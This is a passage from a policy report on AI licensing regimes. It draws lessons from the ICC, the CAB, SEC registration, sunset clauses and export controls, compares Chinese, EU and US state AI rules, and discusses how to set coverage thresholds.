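The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) shrank in stages. In 1980 Congress deregulated much of the railways' pricing and, in the Motor Carrier Act, opened trucking to newcomers. It then abolished the agency with the *ICC Termination Act of 1995* (U.S. Congress, 1995), which President Clinton approved on December 29. The Los Angeles Times' *Demise of the ICC* (1996) called the abolition a paradox because it closed an important era but was also an "empty bit of political theater". Some of the agency's functions moved elsewhere. According to a notice from the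 U.S. Courts, a new Surface Transportation Board took over the railway work, and the Transportation Department took over trucker licensing and insurance rules. Trucking firms still have to deal with an official, but they no longer have to prove that the public needs another trucking firm.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board, 1938 to 1985

Airlines needed a licence from the start of federal economic regulation. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 forbade anyone to run an interstate airline without a certificate, and from 1940 the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) issued them. An applicant had to be "fit, willing and able", and the service had to meet the "public convenience and necessity". The industry had lobbied for regulation, and sixteen airlines that were already flying got certificates automatically.

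The board never admitted another national airline, or "trunk" carrier, to that group, though the statute did not ban new ones. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, explain that the board treated its duty to prevent "destructive competition" as a reason to set a very high hurdle for new entrants. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, 79 airlines applied for trunk status after 1950 and none succeeded. Meanwhile, passenger traffic grew by 14 to 16 percent a year from 1938 to 1977, and mergers cut the original sixteen trunk carriers to eleven. A lawyer who served as acting transportation secretary in 1975 writes on FindLaw that ten survived, with 90 percent of the market.

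Many applicants to the Civil Aeronautics Board never got a refusal they could challenge. White House papers in *Airline Regulatory Reform Legislation* (Cannon, 1975) describe how World Airways, a large charter company, asked in 1967 to fly across the country for $75 one way, far below the going fare. The board held no hearing, and six years later it dismissed the application as "stale". For about five years the board also kept an unannounced moratorium on new routes and refused even to consider major applications. The Ford administration's bill would have made the board hear and decide cases quickly, and would have let applicants appeal dismissals to a court.

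The board also attached conditions. Some airlines could not carry local passengers between two cities on their route, and others had to fly on past a destination regardless of demand. Most of these conditions protected another airline's market. Borenstein and Rose add that the board gave profitable routes to financially weak carriers, and used such awards to reward airlines for serving unprofitable towns. Airlines that hoped for good routes in the future therefore had reason to cooperate with the board.

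The cost to passengers was unusually easy to measure, because the Civil Aeronautics Board had no power over airlines that stayed inside one state. In 1965 the cheapest fare from Boston to Washington was $24.65. Pacific Southwest Airlines flew the same type of aircraft between Los Angeles and San Francisco, a trip only 59 miles shorter, for $11.43. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, concluded that regulated fares were as much as 50 to 100 percent higher than they would have been without regulation.

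Stigler's theory would lead one to expect unusually high profits, yet the airlines did not make them. The board controlled fares, but the statute barred it from controlling schedules. Since airlines could not compete on price, they added flights and flew half-empty planes. When the board raised fares to restore profits, they added more flights. By the early 1970s fewer than 50 percent of seats were filled, while carriers on California's internal routes had filled over 71 percent in the early 1960s. Some of the money from higher fares went to employees, though later estimates put their gain at only 10 to 15 percent of wages.

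The board responded to some of this competition by regulating it too. It restricted first-class and sleeper seating and required some airlines to make stops along the way. Permit systems can also grow in this way, without a crisis or a lobby. Officials control one thing, companies shift their effort to something the rules don't cover, and the officials feel obliged to control that too. Compute thresholds for AI could lead to the same sequence, because developers can shift from training larger models to letting smaller ones reason for longer.

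The board sometimes narrowed its own control. In 1952 it exempted airlines that flew only small aircraft, letting them choose their own routes and fares as long as they met the safety rules. In this report's terms, this was a general permit. The board later raised the limit to 30 seats, and by 1975 more than 200 firms were operating under the exemption, mostly serving small towns that the certificated airlines did not. The exemption may have survived because it did not threaten the trunk airlines. The board could be harsh toward outsiders that looked more like competitors. In 1973 it shut down Voyager 1000, an Indiana travel club that flew its members in its own planes, because it considered the club an airline, according to the encyclopedia entry *Civil Aeronautics Board*.

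### How much the two cases prove

The ICC and the CAB are famous because they went wrong, and a writer who wants to show that permit powers grow will naturally choose them. Stigler himself cited the CAB's refusal to admit new trunk airlines, so the board's record is not an independent test of his theory. A fair test would trace every permit power that Congress created in some period, including those that stayed small and those that officials gave up, as when the United States relaxed its export controls on encryption software. The two cases show that permit powers can grow and how it happens, but not how often.

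Growth may also follow real changes in the hazard. Trucks did not exist in 1887, and a freight regulator that ignored them in 1935 would have covered a shrinking share of freight. An AI agency that extends its rules to new kinds of model may likewise be doing its job. The CAB's record is harder to excuse this way, because rising traffic justifies more staff and airports but is a poor reason to go forty years without a new national airline.

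Both agencies were also economic regulators. Congress wanted fair rates and a stable industry, whereas the proposed AI licences are about safety. When Congress deregulated air fares and routes, it left in place the separate aviation safety rules, which the Federal Aviation Administration still enforces. Borenstein and Rose report little evidence that either kind of regulation affected the other much. This weakens any argument that applies the CAB's history directly to AI. Drug approval is a closer match in purpose. Still, the two kinds of regulation overlap, because a safety licence also decides who may enter a market, and the firms already in it benefit from each refusal, whatever the reason.

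Then there is the fact that Congress abolished both agencies. The table shows how long it took for the permission itself to go.

| Activity | Federal permission began | What Congress did later | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a railway line | 1920 | Kept the requirement, and moved it to a new board in 1996 | Still in force |
| Interstate trucking | 1935 | Opened entry in 1980; truckers must still register and insure | 45 years |
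| Scheduled airline service | 1938 | Opened entry from 1978; airlines must still show that they are fit | 40 years |

So permit powers can shrink. But forty years is a long time to wait for a correction, and in AI it would span roughly the whole career of everyone now in the field.

The benefits of abolishing the CAB are less certain than admirers of deregulation suggest. Borenstein and Rose note that the average price per passenger mile, after inflation, fell by 2.0 percent a year in the decade after 1978, compared with 2.1 percent a year in the decade before. Fares in 2011 were about 26 percent lower than the CAB's formula would have produced, but the formula assumes that airlines fill only 55 percent of their seats. Correcting for today's much fuller planes eliminates that difference, though the CAB's record suggests that planes would not have become so full under its regulation.

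### What brought deregulation about

Critics had attacked the CAB for years before anything happened. The change came within about four years, and several things contributed.

Senator Edward Kennedy chaired an inquiry into the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1975. In *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation* (1976), he wrote that his subcommittee had held ten days of hearings and called 72 witnesses. The hearings publicised the low fares on flights within Texas and California, and how often the board had sided with the airlines. Prices were rising throughout the economy, so an agency that kept fares high was easy to attack. The GAO, Congress's auditor, estimated in *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977) that travellers could have saved over a billion dollars a year between 1969 and 1974.

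The cheap intrastate airlines mattered so much because they undid the imbalance of blame. The harm from a wrongful refusal is normally invisible, but here anyone could see it by comparing the prices of two tickets. Carpenter's argument about reputation fits here too, since the board lost its powers after legislators and economists stopped trusting it.

The board's leaders then began to give up power. President Ford appointed John Robson as chairman in 1975, and in April 1976 the board came out in favour of deregulation. Robson approved discount fares and more charter flights. Alfred Kahn, an economist who had written a standard work on regulation and whom President Carter appointed in 1977, went much further. Both men acted under the old statute. In a debate published as Kennedy, Casey and colleagues (1977), in *Competition in the Airlines*, one participant blamed the board's administration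 of the law rather than the law itself. Robson and Kahn's changes support that view up to a point. The phrase "public convenience and necessity" was so vague that the board could start letting competitors in after using it to keep them out for four decades. The next chairman could therefore have reversed course, so the reformers still wanted an Act.

The airlines no longer all opposed deregulation. FEE, a free-market foundation, dates the split to September 1976, when United declared that it did not fear deregulation. Airwest and Continental had joined it by June 1977. Congress deregulated air cargo first, in November 1977. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission records stiff opposition from other major airlines and from unions to the bill deregulating passenger service, but Carter signed it in October 1978.

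Borenstein and Rose find none of these explanations entirely satisfactory. Congress deregulated trucking, natural gas and banking at around the same time, so Kennedy and Kahn can hardly be the whole cause. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the influence of economic conditions from that of individual politicians. A drafter should not count on the right conditions and politicians coinciding when an AI regime needs to be cut back.

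### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause is supposed to make correcting a permit system routine. It ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so those who want to keep it have to make their case. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about three dozen states had one within five years.

The results disappointed most of the supporters. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey of the states' experience, in *Public Administration Review*, found that about a dozen had already repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took a lot of staff time, and legislatures usually renewed the agency, often with some improvements. In a 2015 *Monthly Labor Review* article, Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found eight cases in forty years of a state ending the licensing of an occupation. In one of them, Alabama stopped licensing barbers in 1983 but began again in 2013.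 A likely reason, based on Stigler's theory, is that barbers attend hearings on barbers' licences and their customers don't. Texas has done better. Its permanent commission and staff have led the legislature to abolish several dozen agencies since the late 1970s.

The federal case most relevant to AI is the Export Administration Act of 1979. It let the Commerce Department require licences for exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The list of items that might need a licence had about 2,400 entries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act*. Congress gave the Act an end date, as it had traditionally done with export controls, and the Act lapsed in 1994. Congress revived it in late 2000, but only until August 20, 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization*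 (2002).

Three days before the Export Administration Act lapsed again, President George W. Bush signed an order that kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That statute lets a president regulate foreign commerce after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. Bush (2002), in *Periodic Report on the National Emergency*, told Congress that the threat was the lapse of the Export Administration Act itself. Exporters went on applying to the same office for the same licences. One of the few practical differences was that penalties for violations were lower under the emergency statute.

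Congress tried to pass a replacement. In the Congressional Record's *Export Administration Act of 2001*, Senator Mike Enzi counted twelve attempts since 1994. His own bill passed the Senate by 85 votes to 14 in September 2001, the Congressional Research Service (2003) reports, but two House committees heavily amended their version and it never became law. The failure had little effect, because the controls continued with or without a new law. From 1994 to 2018, the old Act was in force for less than one year.

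After the lapse, Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018. Congress had always granted export control powers for limited periods, but this Act has no end date. President Trump still renewed the national emergency in August 2020, as Visual Compliance's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Export Control Regulation* (2020) shows, because the new Act had kept some of the old Act's sanctions provisions and left the president to carry them out under emergency powers. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026.

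The airline statute of 1978 also had end dates, and the important ones took effect. The CAB's remaining powers over fares and routes ended by January 1983, and the board closed on January 1, 1985. By then new airlines had entered and the old ones had reorganised their networks, so hardly anyone stood to gain from a renewal. The Act also created subsidies for flights to small towns, and Congress meant to phase these out in the 1980s. The towns and their representatives kept the programme going, and it was still running when Borenstein and Rose wrote in 2014.

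A sunset clause in an AI statute will therefore do little if officials can use another law to impose the same requirement. The clause should name the relevant emergency and export powers and say that none of them may be used to continue the licence after it expires. A later Congress could repeal that provision, but a president could not bypass it by signing an order. Specifying what replaces the licence also helps. Legislators will hesitate to let a safety rule expire with nothing in its place, and will probably renew it without much thought. If the licence is replaced by a duty to notify on the expiry date, they can let it lapse and the government will still receive information.

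### Recognising growth early in an AI regime

Kennedy's subcommittee worked from decades of records. An AI regime could keep the useful kinds of records from its first day, and the two agencies' histories suggest what to look for.

| What to record | What would be a bad sign | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The age of every open application, and how each closed | Files that end as withdrawn, incomplete or out of date, with no decision | World Airways' six-year wait |
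| Which licence holders were in the market before the law | No newcomer has a licence after several years | The sixteen trunk airlines |
| The statutory ground for each condition | Conditions that no ground for refusal would support | Orders to fly on past a destination |
| Who asked for each extension of coverage | Licensed firms asking for rules on their unlicensed rivals | Railways and trucks in 1935 |
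| Changes in the coverage threshold, in both directions | Officials only ever widen coverage | The CAB's small-aircraft exemption, as a good sign |
| The reasons that officials give for decisions | Appeals to the industry's stability or national champions in place of safety | The ICC's "fair rate of return" |
| Policies that applicants learn of only by asking | Any at all | The CAB's route moratorium |

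Some of these signs will be ambiguous. Six applicants are too few for a meaningful refusal rate, and the absence of newcomers may only mean that few companies can afford to train a frontier model. An overseer will learn more from reading individual files than from averages. When officials widen coverage, the overseer should ask which incident or measurement prompted it, and whether the newly covered models have the dangerous capability. If officials can answer, the regime is probably growing in response to the hazard. If they can only say that the models resemble those already covered, it may be growing for the same reasons the CAB's regime did.

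The comparison that discredited the CAB was possible because some airlines operated outside the board's jurisdiction and the government published detailed figures on each carrier and often on each route. AI may lack both conditions. A federal AI licence that covered every American developer would leave only foreign companies for comparison, and much of a licensing file would be secret for good reasons. Even so, an authority can publish how long each application took, what it decided and the statutory ground for its decision without revealing anything about how a model works.

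## Choosing between registration, notification and approval

A light scheme such as registration or notification can turn into approval through a new law, as happened in 1920 when Congress began requiring American railways to get permission to enter the industry. It can also happen under the original law, as it had with American securities registration by the 1950s. A drafter who prefers a light scheme therefore has to think about how it will work once officials and companies are used to it.

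### General and specific permits

In the 1990s the law professor Richard Epstein called regulatory permitting a "racket" for administrative abuse. In *The Permit Power Revisited*, Biber and Ruhl (2014) agree that the power to grant permits is vast and easy to abuse, but think he caricatured how permits work. Many of his complaints apply best to what they call a specific permit, which an agency writes for one applicant after studying their plans. A general permit avoids many of these problems because the agency does its research and takes public comments before anyone applies.

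In a shorter version with the same title, Biber and Ruhl (2016) suggest choosing between general and specific permits by looking at how much harm the activity could do and how much that harm varies from case to case. If both are low, a general permit is best, because studying each case would cost a lot and change little. If both are high, the agency should use specific permits. For mixed cases, they suggest something in between, such as a notice-of-intent system, which works like notification.

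By this measure, only the few most advanced AI models need specific permits, because the possible harm is very large and one model may be far more dangerous than another. A model that can do no more than its competitors' products adds little risk and is much like other such models. Security against theft is a mixed case, because the potential harm is high but every developer needs roughly the same locks and access controls.

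Biber and Ruhl also list reasons to move toward a general permit even when the risk is high, including that individual permits burden small firms too much and that officials can't usefully tailor the conditions to each case. Both reasons apply to AI to some extent, the second because evaluations are still poor. Biber and Ruhl advise against relying on a single reason, especially if it is only that a general permit is easier to get through politically.

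One drawback of general permits is that the public gets a say when the agency writes the permit, but seldom when a company uses it. Under the Clean Water Act, any interested person can ask the agency to make a particular polluter apply individually, but that person would first have to find the project among all the notices. Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016), in *General Permits*, accept general permits in theory but write that agencies such as the Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for filling wetlands, often abuse them in practice. Two of the three are lawyers at an environmental group, so they have seen the cases that went wrong. The Administrative Conference (ACUS) is more favourable, advising that in many circumstances general permits save agencies time or resources without lowering standards.

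### What a general permit for AI models might say

A general permit for releasing models above a coverage threshold could be quite short:

1. The permit covers a model if its scores on the authority's published tests of biological, chemical and hacking ability are no higher than those of some model that has been on public sale for six months.
2. The developer protects the model under the authority's published security standard, and an outside auditor has confirmed this within the past year.
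3. The developer sends a notice giving the model's name, training compute, test scores and auditor. The authority publishes the notice at once, and the developer may release the model ten days later.
4. The authority may require an individual application only by a signed order that names the condition the model fails and gives the evidence. Asking a question does not stop the ten days.
5. The developer may fix faults without sending a new notice, unless the change raises the test scores.
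6. The permit expires after five years, and the authority must take public comments before it issues another.

If Heron scored no higher than a model that was already on sale, Alder could release it ten days after giving notice. If it scored higher on the biological tests, Alder would need a specific permit. Officials would therefore have to decide how much danger is acceptable only for the few models that do something new. Once Heron had been on sale for six months, rival developers could compare their own models with it, and release any that scored no higher after giving notice, without needing a new permit.

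This feature also means that if the authority wrongly approved one dangerous model, every equally dangerous model could follow it six months later. The authority therefore needs the power to remove a model from the comparison list after a serious incident. Alder would also run the tests itself and has an interest in low scores, so the authority could repeat a sample of the tests.

Officials might still try to approve each model informally during the ten days. Biber and Ruhl point out that if an agency substantially reviews and approves each use of a general permit, a court may treat each approval as an individual order and require the procedures for one. This gives officials some reason not to review ordinary notices in that way.

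### How securities registration became clearance

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement disclosing facts about its business and finances. Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. The statement takes effect automatically on the twentieth day after filing, and only then may the company sell (notice in the Federal Register, 2025). The Commission can stop this only by issuing a formal order. Before issuing an order that refuses to let a statement take effect, it must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing (Justia, *2001 U.S. Code*, 2001).

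Although this looks like notification with a short waiting period, in practice most companies wait for the staff to declare their statement effective. *The Securities Act of 1933* (Blackstone, 1957), a lecture to trainees by a senior SEC official, explains why. The bank selling the shares won't fix a price until the last minute, because the market may fall in the meantime. The company therefore leaves the price out of its first filing and adds it later in an amendment. But an amendment restarts the 20-day wait, and the price may be wrong by the time it ends. To avoid this, the company must ask the Commission to "accelerate" the filing so that it takes effect on the day the company sets the price.

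Companies then began to waive the automatic effective date. An SEC rule lets them put a "delaying amendment" on the front page of a filing, which postpones the effective date until the Commission sets one. The staff reads the filing and sends comments, the company revises it, and when the staff is satisfied, the company asks the Commission to accelerate the effective date. Blackstone admitted that no specific section of the Act authorised the staff to review filings and send letters about their deficiencies, but he inferred the authority from the Commission's powers to accelerate filings and to stop misleading ones.

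The test for acceleration is much broader than the test for a stop order. The Commission must consider whether the public has adequate information, and also "the public interest and the protection of investors". Blackstone called acceleration "a privilege and not a right". By the time the SEC (1956) proposed to write its policy down, it had refused acceleration because a company promised to cover its directors' liability under the Act, because controlling shareholders were selling stock without paying their share of the costs, and because of the terms of some preferred stock. It added two more grounds, including that the company or its underwriter was under investigation. The Commission noted that a company it turned down could still wait the 20 days, but the pricing problem made this impractical for most companies.

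Some of these grounds, including the one about investigations, are still in the current rule, eCFR's *Acceleration of effective date*. But the staff enforced at least one important condition that never got into the rule: for years they held up companies that wanted to require investors to settle disputes in private arbitration. Carlton Fields' *SEC Rearranges Score for Declaring Registrations Effective* calls this a long-standing and opaque practice that the SEC never made formal policy. Footnotes to the SEC statement that ended the practice cite as an example a 2012 filing by the Carlyle Group, an investment firm that sought such a clause.

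The SEC's *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers With Certain Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* (2025) ended the practice in September 2025. The Commission reasoned that courts let it consider the "public interest" only on matters that the securities laws put under its authority, and that those laws do not override the federal statute favouring arbitration. Whether investors are better off is debatable. The episode matters to a drafter because a condition affecting every company that wanted a mandatory arbitration clause appeared and disappeared without any change in the Act.

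During the 2025 government shutdown, nobody at the SEC was available to clear filings, but those without a delaying amendment could take effect automatically on their twentieth day. Davis Polk's *New SEC guidance facilitates IPOs during shutdown* (2025) describes this method as "little-used". *Government Shutdown Registration Statements* (Lynn, 2025) cites a law firm's count of 132 filings that chose it between October 1 and November 6, compared with 23 in the 2018–19 shutdown. To the firm's knowledge, none of those 23 took effect. In 2025 the staff had relaxed its position on a rule about leaving the price out of a filing, so companies could set a price without waiting another 20 days. Several share offerings closed that way, according to LexBlog (2025). Gibson Dunn's *Post-Shutdown Guidance for Registration Statements* (2025) reports that, even after the SEC reopened, filings without a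 delaying amendment still took effect on their twentieth day.

Even so, the vast majority of filings kept the delaying amendment while the SEC was closed. Many companies probably wanted the review, because the Act makes directors and underwriters liable for false statements and a second reading by experts catches mistakes. AI developers may likewise want an official's approval as a defence in court, so a register can turn into an approval system even when officials aren't trying to gain power.

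The SEC is now moving somewhat the other way. In 2026 it proposed changes to its delaying-amendment rule (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Registered Offering Reform*, 2026). The same package would open an automatic procedure to about 74 percent of companies that already report to the SEC, up from about 36 percent now (Proskauer, *SEC Proposes Transformative Offering Reform*).

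An AI statute could easily repeat the mistake of restarting the waiting period whenever a filing is amended. Suppose a developer, Alder, may release its model Heron 20 days after filing, but any significant change restarts the 20 days. Alder files on March 1 and expects to release on March 21. On March 15 its testers find a way around a safeguard, and the repair moves the release date to April 4. A second repair on March 30 moves it to April 19. A developer that improves its model every two weeks could never release it unless an official agreed to shorten the wait. It would also have a reason to leave faults unrepaired until after release.

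### China's filings

China requires filings for algorithms and for generative AI. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days after the service starts, the provider must file its name, the type of algorithm, where it uses it and a report assessing its own risks. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, then issues a filing number or explains what is missing.

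The process for generative AI is more demanding, although the Interim Measures of 2023 describe it only as a security assessment plus the algorithm filing. The provider generally applies to the provincial office, which reads the papers, tries out the model and passes the file to the CAC in Beijing. The tests come largely from a technical standard of February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, whose successor became a national standard in 2025. Under the 2024 text the provider

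- checks at least 4,000 samples of its training data by hand, of which 96 percent must be acceptable;
- puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model, of which it must answer 90 percent acceptably;
- shows that the model refuses at least 95 percent of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of questions it ought to answer.

These numbers are precise, but they limit discretion very little because somebody has to decide which answers are acceptable, and the criteria can be vague. The first group of risks in the standard, for example, is content that violates "core socialist values", so an official can reach almost any conclusion about a politically sensitive answer.

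A company can train a model and use it internally without filing, since the Measures apply to services offered to the public in China. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the CAC may take down a public service that has not completed its filing, particularly if it has many users or produces illegal content, and that app stores must check compliance before they list a service. A live product must also display its filing or registration number. The filing therefore works as a licence for any provider that wants a large public audience.

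The CAC had accepted 64 generative AI services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025) in China Daily. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) gives a total of 796 by February 28, 2026. Its *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 72 for March and April, which makes 868 if none dropped out. The total has grown by about 35 a month since the end of 2024. These figures count only accepted services, so they don't show how many providers failed, gave up or are still waiting.

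An application that merely connects to a model with an accepted filing needs only a registration with the local office, and 481 applications had one by the end of February. Biber and Ruhl recommend a similar approach, which they call piggybacking, where another permit already addresses most of the harm. An American regime could also require only registration from companies that build products on somebody else's model.

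Since July 15, 2026, the CAC has also applied separate measures to AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* (2026). Chambers adds that such a service must undergo a security assessment once it reaches certain sizes, such as a million registered users. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a real problem, so the CAC may have extended its control at least partly in response to it.

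### The European Union and the American states

The EU's AI Act uses notification. A company must tell the European Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model meets a training-compute threshold, or after it learns that the model will. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", so the company must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act sets no waiting period after the notice. The Commission cannot refuse the notice, but it can reject a company's argument that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold.

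The Commission's main powers apply after the notice. Since August 2, 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 it can also ask a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a company that ignores the request. Oddly, the Commission may ask for risk reduction only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but a request for withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". A company that expects the Commission to use this power may well ask for its view before a release. Drafters who copy the EU model should set a stricter test for withdrawal or recall than for risk reduction.

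California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes their laws as sharing one template. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report when they release a model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires identical frameworks and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In both states the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the rules, but no official has to approve a model before its release.

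New York adds a register, starting on January 1, 2027. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company, its offices, its major owners and three contacts. Developers must renew it every two years or when something material changes, and must pay a share of the state office's running costs.

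Statutes normally create a licence with wording like "no large frontier developer may". The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the new office can make rules. An ambitious official could use those rules to ask for evaluation results and then treat a thin answer as no statement. However, the section gives nobody the power to reject a statement, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day after a hearing. A company that earns $500 million a year could afford to pay that and carry on, since $365,000 a year is less than a tenth of one percent of its revenue. The larger danger is probably that banks or customers would refuse to deal with a company that was operating unlawfully.

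From January 1, 2028, Illinois will also require developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from relying on developers' own documents to verifying them. Developers must also report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). The annual audit doesn't give any official the power to hold back a release. If a state later decides who may work as an auditor, for example by keeping a register of approved ones, that decision will need grounds and an appeal too, because an official who could strike off a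 developer's auditor would have considerable leverage over the developer.

| Regime | Can the developer release before an official responds? | What an official may refuse or order |
|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI filing | In practice no, if the service is open to the public | May refuse to accept the filing; may take down an unfiled service |
| EU AI Act | Yes | May reject the claim that a model poses no systemic risk; may later request its restriction, withdrawal or recall |
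| California SB 53 | Yes | Nothing before release; the attorney general may sue |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, once it has filed and paid its share | No stated power to refuse a filing; may fine a developer that has not filed or has filed false information |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Nothing before release; the attorney general may seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's office may also accept federal laws or guidance in place of its own incident-reporting rules, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* notes. This is a smaller discretion, but if the office declines, developers may have to report the same incident twice in different forms.

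### Telling a register from a disguised licence

Biber and Ruhl treat a scheme as a permit, whatever its name, if a statute gives an agency discretion, subject to review by a court, to grant permission for something otherwise prohibited. New York's register falls outside this definition because nobody grants anything. But the definition depends on what the law provides, and it would miss much of the SEC's power, since a company may legally wait out the 20 days. A drafter needs to ask some more practical questions:

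1. Can a developer that has filed go ahead without hearing from anyone? If every correction restarts a waiting period, the honest answer may be no.
2. Who decides whether a filing is complete? A closed list of facts, such as names and training compute, leaves little to argue about. A duty to show that the risks are "adequately" managed lets an official reject almost any filing.
3. What happens to the model if the filing is bad? A fine leaves it on the market, whereas removal from Hadfield and colleagues' registry would take it off.
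4. Does anyone else have to check the register? Once app stores, cloud companies or government buyers may deal only with registered models, a missing number can keep a model off the market without any order against it.
5. Does the developer need a favour from the same officials? Companies needed acceleration from the SEC, which could attach conditions to it that the Act did not contain. Early release or an exemption from a test could have the same effect in AI.

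A reader can answer these questions from the text of a bill. Once the scheme is running, the authority should publish the share of developers that released a model on the automatic date without first getting an official's agreement. If that share falls close to zero while the statute stays the same, developers are treating registration as if it were a licence.

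## Defining who is covered and the grounds for refusal

The scope of a licence depends mainly on its coverage threshold and the grounds for refusal. An official who can lower the threshold can require more companies to hold a licence without the legislature's approval. If the grounds for refusal are vague enough, the same official can reject almost any applicant.

### Five kinds of threshold

| Threshold | Example | Who can change it | What it tends to miss |
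|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 operations in the EU, 10^26 in California | In the EU, the Commission by delegated act; in California, the legislature | Efficient small models, and models that reason for a long time |
| Training cost | $100 million in the final text of California's vetoed SB 1047 | The legislature | Dangerous abilities that have become cheap |
| Revenue or research spending | $500 million of revenue in California's SB 53 | The legislature | Revenue misses a rich laboratory with nothing on sale |
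| Capability | Matching the performance of a 2024 model of a given size | Whoever writes the tests | Abilities that nobody tested |
| Official designation | The European Commission's power to name a model | The same official, case by case | Little, so the greater risk is that it covers too much |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations to American policy. It required companies to report on models trained with more compute than that, or with more than 10^23 operations if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the best models at the time of its publication had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so nobody knew what a model above the threshold could do. The order let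 the Commerce Department replace these figures with technical conditions of its own, so the department could choose what to measure as well as where to set the threshold. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have let an agency change only the amount of compute.

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward it. It would therefore cover Alder's Heron, which passed the threshold only through later training. SB 1047's final text had a separate rule for fine-tuning that applied only if the original model was already above the threshold. Heron's original model was not, so Alder could have argued that SB 1047 did not cover Heron.

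Developers have a reason to report a figure just under the line. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, suggest requiring two separate estimates. The developer would calculate compute from the size of the model and the amount of training text, and again from the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. For Heron's main run, 50,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, working at 40 percent of that speed, would need about 52 days:

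50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (52 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 9 × 10^25

If Alder's records show the chips running for 80 days, officials can ask what they did for the other 28.

Legislators add a cost threshold to spare small companies, but falling prices keep changing what it covers. SB 1047's final text covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, a figure that only a new statute could have changed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that chips have delivered 49 percent more performance per dollar each year since 2023. At that rate, a training run that cost $150 million when the law took effect would cost about $101 million a year later and would drop out of coverage within weeks, although the model would be just as capable.

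Revenue is easy to check but a weak sign of danger. SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers that, with their affiliates, take in more than $500 million a year. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product, so a revenue threshold would have missed it. The research-spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would cover such a company once it spent enough on research. They also expect this threshold to need fewer changes, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models, and they expect legislators without technical training to understand spending more easily than training methods.

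A capability threshold comes closest to what people fear, but nobody can apply it with confidence until the model exists. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to match one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That would have covered efficient small models, but applying it would have required some guesswork about what a 2024 model trained with that much compute could do. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the more serious problem that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding one brought them under the law. A drafter can reduce this problem by requiring every developer above a low compute threshold to run the same published tests.

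Coverage could also depend on whether a model is new. American chemicals law places special controls on any "new" substance, meaning one that is not on an inventory kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. An AI law could similarly cover only models that go beyond those officials have already examined, and models would leave its scope as officials came to understand them.

### Designation, and a threshold that developers cannot see

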